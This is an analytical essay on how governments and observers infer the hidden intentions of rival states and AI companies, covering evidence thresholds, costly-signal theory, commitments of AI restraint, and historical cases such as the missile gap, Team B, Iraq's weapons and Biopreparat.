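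Forecasters can also use some evidence that courts distrust. American federal courts generally don't let lawyers argue that someone probably did something because they have done similar things before, although lawyers can use past conduct for other purposes, including to prove intent. Courts are also wary of bare statistics. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the example of a rodeo where only 499 of 1,000 spectators paid. Any given spectator more likely than not got in without paying (a 50.1% chance), but it would seem unjust to make one pay damages on that evidence alone, because it applies equally to the 499 who bought tickets. Incentives are similar evidence, because every company in the same position has them.

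The largest difference is in how sure each needs to be. Let F be the harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and M the harm from failing to act on one that turns out to be true. If p is the probability of the claim, acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F / (F + M)

In a civil trial, wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving a plaintiff uncompensated, so F equals M and the threshold is 50%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. (Courts themselves avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt.)

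A government that suspects a rival of planning to steal its companies' AI models faces very different stakes from a court. Suppose extra security would waste $50 million if the rival has no such plan, and going without it would cost a net $950 million if the rival does. The government should then pay for the security if it thinks the probability of such a plan is above 5% (50 / (50 + 950)), even if no court would accept its evidence as proof. The threshold for sabotaging the rival's data centre would be far higher.

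A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that a named executive lied can use that figure to forecast what the company will do. Writing that the executive lied requires much stronger evidence because a published accusation, like a court's judgment, can badly harm someone innocent.

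## Can outsiders learn what a state or company intends?

Outsiders can learn something about what a state or company intends, but seldom enough to be confident, and what they learn can soon be outdated. A government cannot demand a rival's files as a court can, so it has to judge from what the rival says, builds and does, and the rival knows others are watching. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much this evidence reveals about intentions.

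### Rosato's case for lasting doubt

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, Rosato's policy brief for International Security on the same argument, defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know such plans, and they can lie if asked.

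Rosato also doubts that outsiders can work out a state's plans indirectly. Knowing a state's motive does not reveal its intent, because a state that wants only security might seek it peacefully or by destroying its rivals. Shared values don't guarantee peace either. In the First World War, Germany fought four other powers that Rosato classes as liberal. Behaviour is hard to read because great powers need weapons for attack as well as defence, and because they can join international institutions and then break the rules. Peaceful states sometimes pretend to be aggressive to deter an attack. Even a correct reading of today's plans may be useless in five years if new leaders have taken over or the balance of power has changed.

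Four scholars replied to Rosato in the same journal (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015, *Correspondence*). Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are prominent in a tradition which holds that states can reveal peaceful aims through their actions. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) lists the actions this tradition relies on: cutting forces, passing up easy conquests, signing arms control agreements, and buying defensive weapons even when offensive ones would be more efficient. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the underlying claim that a peaceful state should always be able to find an action that gives up enough to be credible but is not too dangerous to risk.

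The two sides partly answer different questions. Rosato asks whether a state can be confident, while much of the other side's case requires only that evidence can change an estimate. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has hostile plans, and that a peaceful state would be three times as likely as a hostile one to withdraw its troops from a neighbouring country. If the rival withdraws, the chance of hostile plans falls to 25%. The government still can't be confident, but it has a much weaker case for an arms build-up. Rosato's conclusion that intense competition between the United States and a fully risen China is "virtually inevitable" follows only if governments respond to a small doubt much as they would to a large one.

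Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, because a withdrawal this year is much weaker evidence about whoever governs in ten years than about the leaders who ordered it.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Governments may not weigh the evidence as either side thinks they should. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out which evidence governments looked at. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter, American views of it in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

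Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. The first is that they look at its military strength. The second is that they look at its risky or binding actions, such as invading a country or signing a treaty. The third is that leaders rely on vivid impressions and their own theories, while intelligence agencies rely on whatever they are best at measuring. The records fitted the third explanation best.

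President Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army in early 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw the intervention as part of a larger Soviet design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union was exploiting an opportunity. That February, Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. The table included nothing about Soviet military capabilities.

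The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 changed Carter's mind but not Vance's. Vance thought the Soviet Union had acted mainly in self-defence and had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan. Carter's reaction was partly personal. He had met Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding, so he felt Brezhnev had betrayed him.

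American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions largely from Soviet weapons. A 1979 estimate predicted that over the next three to five years the Soviet Union would seek political advantage from its growing military superiority. Agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected more aggression. George Tenet, a former director of central intelligence, later said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

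While Reagan was president, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a treaty with unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan, and proposed competitive elections. Glaser and Kydd's tradition would count these steps as informative. They impressed Reagan, but so did four summit meetings and small favours, such as exit permits for people on lists he had given Gorbachev. By the end of his presidency, Reagan was calling Gorbachev a friend. The former defence secretary Caspar Weinberger knew about the same treaty and withdrawal, but wrote in 1990 that neither meant the Soviet Union had given up its "long-term aggressive designs".

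Weinberger in effect gave both acts a likelihood ratio of about 1, because he thought a hostile Soviet Union would have done the same. Any one concession could be read this way, but if an observer reads every concession this way, no concession can change that observer's belief in hostility. Reagan's method also had a weakness, because a skilled deceiver can be good company. Carter too had left a summit believing that he understood a Soviet leader.

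Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right about Soviet intentions. Rosato's 2021 book counts the end of the Cold War as a case in which both sides kept mistrusting each other. American intelligence estimates partly support this, since from 1985 to 1987 they described Gorbachev's overtures as a way to protect Soviet influence and military power. Reagan's growing trust shows that a leader can become much more confident about a rival, but not that the whole government will agree.

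These findings matter to anyone who reads that a government "believes" a rival is racing to build AGI. An intelligence agency may have counted chips and data centres, which are evidence of capability, while a president may be relying on an impression of a foreign leader formed in person.

### Seeing a plan where there was none

Observers can also misread a rival that is not trying to deceive them. In 1968 the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that governments tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see only the finished policy, not the bargaining, misunderstandings and disobedience that produced it. They find it simpler to explain the policy as the result of a rational plan, even though they know they could not explain their own government's actions this way.

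Jervis cites a dispute between the United States and Germany over Samoa in the late 1880s. Each country's agents on the islands behaved provocatively, and each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit which targets they bombed. This failed partly because neither air force could aim as well as it thought, so bombs that missed looked like a change of policy.

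Jervis thought that people take too much credit when a rival does what they want, and blame the rival's nature when it doesn't. Critics of an AI company may show the same bias. If the company delays a model after they complain, they may conclude that their pressure worked, and if it releases the model early, they may blame greed. In either case, the timing might instead have depended on how long engineers took to fix a fault.

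If Jervis is right, conduct that looks coordinated is weaker evidence of a secret plan than it seems, because the observer has probably underestimated how often confusion, or several people acting separately, would produce the same conduct.

### Signals that an impostor would not send

A costly signal is a move that an actor with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to send one. An actor can tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer if it later breaks its word, for example by publicly promising to defend an ally, so that voters would punish a retreat. Or it can sink costs by spending something it cannot recover whatever it does next, such as money to fortify a disputed border.

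Tying hands is usually better for an honest actor, because the penalty falls only on an actor that breaks its word. Sinking costs burdens honest and dishonest actors alike, so it works only if the honest actor has more reason to accept the burden.

Kai Quek later added instalment costs and reducible costs. In 2023, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four-part scheme to AI in their report *Decoding Intentions*. The AI examples in this table are hypothetical.

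| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Whether its later conduct matters | Traditional example | Example about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Fortifying a border | Building a centre for testing AI models |
| Instalment cost | Later, perhaps repeatedly | No | Maintaining a military base in an ally's territory | Paying every year for inspectors at a data centre |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Staking a leader's reputation on a promise | Signing a contract with a penalty for releasing an untested model |
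| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes | Leaving a deposit that it gets back by keeping a promise |

Most research on costly signals has been about threats, and Yoder argues that it is harder to signal goodwill than determination. A state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it no longer has to, whatever it ultimately wants, so its good behaviour now is weak evidence of its intentions. Proving goodwill is also more dangerous, because a peaceful state that disarms may become vulnerable to other states, while a determined state loses nothing by promising to fight.

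Observers may also misjudge which aim an act serves. In the 1930s Nazi Germany said that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its demands seem limited. In the late nineteenth century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere. Once these were resolved in America's favor, the two countries' remaining aims were largely compatible. A British observer who took the disputes as a sign of general hostility would have made the opposite mistake.

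Even the standard account of threats has critics. Reich predicts that truly determined states in a crisis won't send costly signals, and that others will therefore take a state's investment in diplomacy as a sign of hesitation.

Yoder suggests that reassurance may still be possible, because the worried state can improve the evidence about its rival's intentions. It might oppose a rising rival to a limited degree whatever the rival does. A hostile rival would then gain less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly acts would be better evidence of friendly intentions. Or the worried state might withdraw from a region and observe what the rival does when its presence no longer constrains the rival there. The second approach is a better test of intent but riskier, because a hostile rival might take the region.

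### Promising not to use overwhelming power

A state that expected to become much stronger than all others would find it hardest to reassure them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest accept that this may prove technically impossible and that rivals might fear it anyway. A frightened rival might start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later.

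Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States would choose not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. They present it as self-interest, since the United States would suffer badly in a major war even if it won. The strategy has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

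One analysis models this problem as a game between a leading state and its rival. The leader is either aggressive or restrained, and a restrained leader gains nothing by dominating the rival. Only the leader knows which type it is. It first decides whether to promise restraint. The rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to keep any promise it made.

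Suppose that an aggressive leader gains 100 from domination and the rival loses 200, that each side loses 50 in a preventive war, and that the rival will attack any leader that refuses to promise. The table shows what the leader receives if the rival waits.

| Leader's type and choice | If breaking the promise costs 20 | If breaking the promise costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, breaks the promise | 80 | −50 |
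| Aggressive, keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Restrained, breaks the promise | −20 | −150 |
| Restrained, keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |

If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 20, an aggressive leader promises restraint, waits for its advantage and then breaks its word, for a net gain of 80. A restrained leader makes the same promise and intends to keep it. Because both types promise, the rival learns nothing from the promise and has to rely on its prior estimate of the chance that the leader is aggressive. If that estimate is above 25%, the rival does better to attack, since a 25% chance of losing 200 is as bad as the certain loss of 50 from attacking.

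With a penalty of 150, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise, because breaking it would leave the leader 50 worse off than doing nothing. The rival can safely wait, but it learns nothing about what the leader wants, because both types of leader make the promise. A commitment can therefore make a state's conduct predictable while its motive remains hidden, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the commitment.

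Sunk costs work much less well in this game. Suppose the leader could show restraint only by spending 100 now. An aggressive leader would pay, because it would recover the whole sum through domination and avoid a war that would cost it 50. A restrained leader would recover nothing, so it would rather fight the war. Paying would therefore show that the leader was aggressive. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader pays them whatever it later does with its power.

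A promise can reveal the leader's type in the unusual case where an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than either keep or break its word. For example, an aggressive leader that feared its rival would catch up might value an unused advantage at −60. With a penalty of 170, breaking the promise to dominate its rival would leave it with −70. It would prefer immediate war at −50 and refuse to promise, while a restrained leader would promise.

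### Why today's penalties may not last

The penalty for breaking a promise must still deter the leading AI developer after it has gained its advantage. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. A fine that would be enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy had grown many times larger because of AI.

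The type-shift problem, which is Rosato's point about future intentions in mathematical form, is that the leader's aims may change. A restrained president may lose an election or grow more ambitious as domination becomes achievable. A penalty of 150 would deter a government that valued domination at 100, but not a successor that valued it at 300. With the numbers in this example, the rival should wait only if it puts the chance of such a change at 25% or less.

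Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, because none is likely to be enough alone. One would require the president to consult Congress before using force. The wording would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, so an attack by unmanned weapons that was over in an hour could fall outside that definition. Another would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. But users often find ways round such rules, and a rival would also need to know that no other powerful systems were hidden elsewhere.

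More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would be a reducible cost, because the United States could use the chips for as long as it kept its word not to attack. It might be able to take them back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

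Some reassurances could increase the danger. If the government announced new controls on secret weapons developed with AI, the announcement might signal that such weapons would soon exist.

### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be very hard to prove to a rival certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. They think real rivals will be less certain, and that this makes restraint easier to prove.

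The earlier example shows why. Suppose the rival puts the chance that such an advantage is technically possible at 70%, the chance that the leader would then get it at 60%, and the chance that the leader would then use it to dominate others at 80%. The chance of domination is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34, or about 34%

This is above the 25% threshold, so the rival does better to attack. If the leader's measures reduced only the last figure, from 80% to 50%, the total would fall to 21% and the rival would do better to wait, even though it would still think the leader as likely as not to abuse its power. If the rival were certain of the first two steps, the last figure would have to fall to 25%, which would require far stronger evidence.

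The reassurance may also need to last only a limited time. For example, a rival that expects to catch up within ten years does not need a permanent promise.

This is a good argument for modest measures, but it works only if the rival changes its estimate when it sees them. Weinberger did not change his, and an intelligence agency that judges intentions by military strength might pay little attention to an act of Congress. The argument is also most useful when the rival is close to its threshold, because a rival that puts the risk at 5% doesn't need the reassurance and one that puts it at 90% won't get enough.

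### Which acts could distinguish sincere AI companies

Some observers may not distinguish an American company's intentions from its government's. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company may therefore have to reassure foreign governments as well as its customers and regulators.

Suppose a sincere developer would accept a real loss to reduce a danger it warns about, while an insincere one wants only the reputation. Rosenstock points out that a statement of ethical principles is a signal of sincerity only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave differently from those that don't. A signal is less reliable when a company can easily send it without the conduct that is supposed to go with it. Once outsiders start rewarding a signal, companies also have a reason to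 find easier ways to produce it. If investors began counting safety researchers, for instance, a company could give that title to some of its other engineers.

An outside audit can be a much better signal, because a company with something to hide risks more by agreeing to one. Suppose an audit costs 5 in fees and staff time and improves a company's reputation by 30. A company with no hidden problem gains 25. A company concealing a serious problem also faces a 60% chance of discovery, which would do 100 in damage. Its expected result is 30 − 5 − 60 = −35, so it refuses. But if it can choose a friendly auditor and restrict what the auditor sees, the chance of discovery may be only 10%. Its expected result is then 30 − 5 − 10 = 15, so it agrees too. Anyone judging an audit therefore needs to know who chose the auditor, what the auditor could examine, and whether the company could block publication.

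Even a thorough audit mainly tests conduct, so a company that behaves well only because it fears a scandal would pass as easily as one that cares about the public.

Binding commitments work like the promise with a penalty of 150. If a contract would make a company owe a ruinous sum for releasing an untested model, outsiders can expect the company to test its models whether or not it is sincere. A policy that the company can rewrite at will gives much less assurance, as does an informal understanding like the one Musk and OpenAI disputed in court. Contracts can weaken for the same reasons as promises between states. Managers leave, and a company may be able to afford a penalty that would ruin it this year once AI has made it much richer.

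Forgone revenue is good evidence of sincerity only if the company gets little in return. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Suppose such a delay costs a company 40 in revenue. A sincere company that values preventing misuse at 60 would accept the loss. An insincere one that values the prestige of caution at 25 would sell the model at once. But if private use of the model gives either company a head start worth another 30, waiting is worth 55 to the insincere company, which is more than the 40 it loses, so it also waits.

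Anthropic's own staff could use Mythos Preview. A company that also kept its own researchers from using a withheld model, except to test it and make it safe, would give much stronger evidence of sincerity, because it would be giving up the head start as well as the sales. A sincere company could still have good reasons to use the model internally, such as finding and fixing flaws in its own software.

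Pausing the training of new models would be an even greater sacrifice, because rivals could gain ground every month. Rosenstock notes that a signal that requires sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. A sincere company might refuse to pause because it expected a less careful rival to take the lead.

If few sincere companies would pause on their own, and far fewer insincere ones would, a pause is strong evidence of sincerity, but the lack of one is very weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose 10% of sincere companies and 1% of insincere ones would pause for six months on their own. An observer who starts with even odds that a company is sincere should raise the probability to about 91% if it pauses, but lower it only to about 48% if it doesn't. A sincere company would risk less by offering to pause if everyone else does, but an insincere one could safely make the same offer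 if it expected its rivals to refuse. The offer would be stronger evidence if the company also agreed in advance to inspections and to a penalty for backing out once its rivals had accepted.

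## What happened when governments assumed a rival's secret aims?

Governments have often had to act on guesses about a rival's secret aims. Captured files, satellite photographs and defectors later showed that some of those guesses were badly wrong. In three famous cases, the United States feared weapons that its rival did not have. In a fourth, American experts argued about what the Soviet Union ultimately wanted. In a fifth, many outsiders believed a Soviet promise that the Soviet government was secretly breaking.

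### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) warned that uranium might make an extremely powerful new kind of bomb possible. He pointed to two signs of German interest. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and an institute in Berlin, where the son of a senior German official worked, was repeating American research on uranium.

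Both signs fitted a bomb project, but also ordinary research by a government that wanted to keep a promising metal for itself. The fear depended more on Germany's abilities, since scientists there had been the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. Without firm evidence to the contrary, they assumed that its best scientists had the support of all of German industry.

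Roosevelt approved an atomic programme, later known as the Manhattan Project, in October 1941. In its peak year it cost about 0.4% of US GDP, according to Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Hitler, however, decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) explains that his armaments minister and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that other weapons needed the materials and workers.

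The Americans took more than two years to find out that Germany had no serious atomic bomb project, partly because of their own secrecy. Their military intelligence officers knew nothing about atomic energy, so they could not have recognised evidence of a German bomb. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that there was no serious project, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the evidence too indirect to rely on.

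The army therefore created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. Two Italian physicists told them that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944 the team captured papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the team's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, who later called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence". Groves waited for more tangible evidence. In April 1945 his men found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of Europe's supply, near Stassfurt. He wrote only after this find that Germany could definitely not use an atomic bomb in the war.

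After the surrender the Allies held ten German scientists in an English country house full of hidden microphones. The scientists were astonished to hear about Hiroshima. Because they didn't know anyone was listening (one of them, Werner Heisenberg, laughed at the idea), their surprise is good evidence that Germany had not been close to a bomb. Their motives are less certain. Heisenberg later suggested that he and his colleagues had held back for moral reasons, while Groves thought they had got the physics wrong.

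The case for starting the Manhattan Project depended on the threat of a German bomb, but the project continued after that threat had gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb. *Rotblat Account* gives several reasons why others stayed. Most often they wanted to know whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, some feared for their careers, and most were content to let others decide how to use it.

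Groves may have had another reason for building the bomb. Rotblat remembered him saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, but Rotblat was recalling the remark forty years later and no longer knew the exact words. Groves certainly saw the Soviet Union as a rival by March 1945, when 612 American bombers destroyed a German nuclear plant at his request because it lay in the planned Soviet zone. Security officers made Rotblat promise not to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among them. The historian Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that the familiar story that Rotblat left for purely ethical reasons is too simple.

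### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites. In response, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate. If the Soviet Union built hundreds of ICBMs first, it could destroy most American bombers on the ground, or threaten to.

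The tests and satellites showed what Soviet engineers could do, but few Americans had any idea how many missiles the factories were making. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that they were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to build and deploy ICBMs of its own. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepts that its estimates contributed to the crisis but blames it on Soviet successes in space and missile tests and on public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones.

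Spies, intercepted communications and photographs, some from the first reconnaissance satellites, provided most of the missing information during 1961. The table compares the main figures.

| Who gave the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1960–61 | In 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force and CIA in 1958, as Daniel Ellsberg recalled | Several hundred | – |
| Head of Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
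| Joint estimate of the intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Ellsberg's later memoir | 4 | – |
| Later joint estimate, using new evidence | – | 105–120 |

Ellsberg, who later leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, was an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. Belfield attributes the figure of four missiles to an estimate of June 1961, but that estimate was higher. The agencies sharply reduced it in September, in a document published by the State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Their new range started at only a few working launchers. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, more than every 1961 estimate of the Soviet force except the Air Force's.

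People who accepted the new numbers still disagreed about what they showed about Soviet aims. Ellsberg reasoned that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in the only years when a surprise attack might have disarmed the United States. It had chosen not to, which in his view "virtually demolished" the belief that Soviet leaders were bent on world conquest. The intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs, and thought the first model had been too cumbersome to build in quantity.

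The agencies' forecast for 1963 was good. A later estimate in the State Department's records put the number of working Soviet launchers that October at 105 to 120. But this doesn't show the agencies were right about Soviet aims in 1958. Soviet leaders might always have wanted a large force, or they might have decided to build one after the Americans did. In any case, the United States didn't slow its own programme once it knew it was ahead.

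Khrushchev had been hiding how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Someone who expects deception from a rival usually imagines a secret build-up, but a government with few missiles also has a reason to lie.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had far more missiles, and the dispute was about why it wanted them. A board of outside advisers to President Ford believed the CIA and its partner agencies were underestimating the threat. In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA and later president, agreed to let three groups of outsiders examine the same secret data as the government's analysts. Two groups studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet objectives. The name Team B usually refers to the third group.

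Team B concluded that the Soviet Union sought world domination, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and might become most threatening between 1980 and 1983. Excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) set out its case. The team accused government analysts of relying on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources while neglecting "soft" data, such as Soviet military doctrine. It also accused them of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival's leaders think like one's own.

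These were reasonable criticisms, since a photograph of a missile doesn't show what the missile is for, and Soviet generals did not necessarily share American ideas about deterrence. But Team B was less careful with its own inferences. It took aggressive Soviet acts, such as support for one side in Angola's civil war, as signs of a growing willingness to take risks. It explained Soviet caution as waiting for the balance of power to shift in Moscow's favor, and détente and arms control talks as better ways to compete. Because it read aggression, caution and negotiation all as parts of one plan, almost no Soviet behavior could have counted against its claim.

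Team B made a plainer error about submarines. The United States relied on missile submarines because they were hard to find, and navies usually found submarines by listening for them. According to the reference article *Team B*, government analysts thought the Soviet navy would not deploy much better detection equipment within ten years, and Team B disagreed. It knew the Soviets had researched methods that did not depend on sound. When it found no such system in service, it said this was hard to understand and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. Earl Warren had made the same mistake about the absence of saboteurs.

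The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that the choice of members for the study of Soviet objectives had decided its result in advance. The committee thought the two technical groups had been more useful. It also criticised the CIA and its partners for sending fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious opponents. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for an attempt to force a bleaker official estimate. This was itself a claim about a hidden motive, but he had some evidence for it, since the advisory board's letters showed that its members had objected to the estimates' conclusions from the start.

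The Senate committee rejected a newspaper report that Team B had completely reversed the official estimate. But details of the exercise leaked to the press, and Hart believed the leaks helped justify new weapons. Their effect on the American military build-up of the 1980s is hard to separate from that of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

No discovery has settled whether Team B was right about Soviet aims. The dangerous years passed without a Soviet attack, and by the end of the 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev was giving up territory and missiles. A supporter of Team B can reply that American rearmament deterred the Soviet leaders of 1980, or that Gorbachev had different aims from the leaders of 1976. The National Institute for Public Policy, which is sympathetic to Team B, still credited it in 2025 with exposing flaws in American intelligence.

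### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also thought it had biological weapons, mobile factories to make more, and probably up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. President George W. Bush's administration cited such assessments to justify invading Iraq in March 2003. The Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report* describes them as the core rationale for the war.

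After the invasion, a large American-led team searched Iraq. It found no sign that the country had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological stockpiles or mobile factories, and no substantial chemical stocks. A presidential commission chaired by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, then examined how the agencies had gone wrong. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission as telling the president that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments.

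The WMD Commission's *Case Study* does not blame the intelligence agencies for suspecting Iraq. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for weapons he had declared. Only a handful of his advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy stocks, so even a spy near the top of the government might not have known the truth. The agencies had also made the opposite mistake earlier, by underestimating Iraq. In November 1990 they thought it was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected.

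For the next decade, that surprise affected how analysts read evidence. Their reasonable suspicion hardened into a presumption, and they began to ask for proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Some treated information that contradicted the presumption as evidence of concealment.

When Iraq bought strong aluminium tubes, most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts called a "cover story". The tubes could have been used in centrifuges, but they had exactly the same dimensions and material as the tubes of ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The post-war search team concluded that rockets were the best explanation. Asking whether the tubes could go into a centrifuge addressed Iraq's capability, but to learn its intent, analysts needed to ask whether the purchase was more likely from a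 country building centrifuges or from one building rockets, and the matching dimensions clearly favoured rockets.

Almost all the information about mobile biological factories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. The commission also found that frequent items in the president's daily intelligence briefing could look like confirmation when they all came from the same source.

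Counting the same report more than once can cause a very large error. A reader who puts the chance of a secret factory at 10% should raise it to 25% after seeing a report that is three times as likely if the factory exists as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio of 3). If that report appears in five briefings and the reader counts each as new evidence, the odds rise from 1:9 to 243:9, or about 96%.

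The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgments. It had no authority to investigate how politicians used those judgments, a limit noted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. Its findings therefore explain the agencies' mistake better than they explain the decision to go to war.

### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but set up no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories that made medicines and vaccines. It also secretly developed weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox, as part of what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history.

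The programme depended partly on a false belief about the Americans. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty too. But President Nixon had announced the end of the American programme in November 1969, and his administration destroyed its weapons. Giving up a whole class of weapons is a sacrifice that ought to reassure a rival, but it did not reassure Soviet leaders. Soviet officials and institute staff also depended on the programme for their jobs, so it might have continued even if the leaders had believed Nixon.

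Many outsiders made the opposite mistake and trusted the Soviet Union. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which can spread anthrax, and several respected Western scientists found this plausible. But like most official denials, these were weak evidence. The Soviet signature on the treaty was little better, because the treaty had no inspections and a state that planned to cheat would have signed it as readily as an honest one.

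The decisive evidence came from people, because satellites were of limited use: a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet weapons programme. British and American inspectors visited several sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work, though their hosts still denied everything. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed, and Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States and described it in detail. Scientists who investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak later showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the military laboratory.

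Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet some sixteen years passed before an insider exposed it to the West, so a large secret need not come out quickly. The delay is still compatible with Grimes's model of leaks. At his lowest leak rate, a secret known to 30,000 people has about a 16% chance of lasting sixteen years, and many Biopreparat employees probably never knew what their work was for.

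### Belfield's warning to people who work on AI

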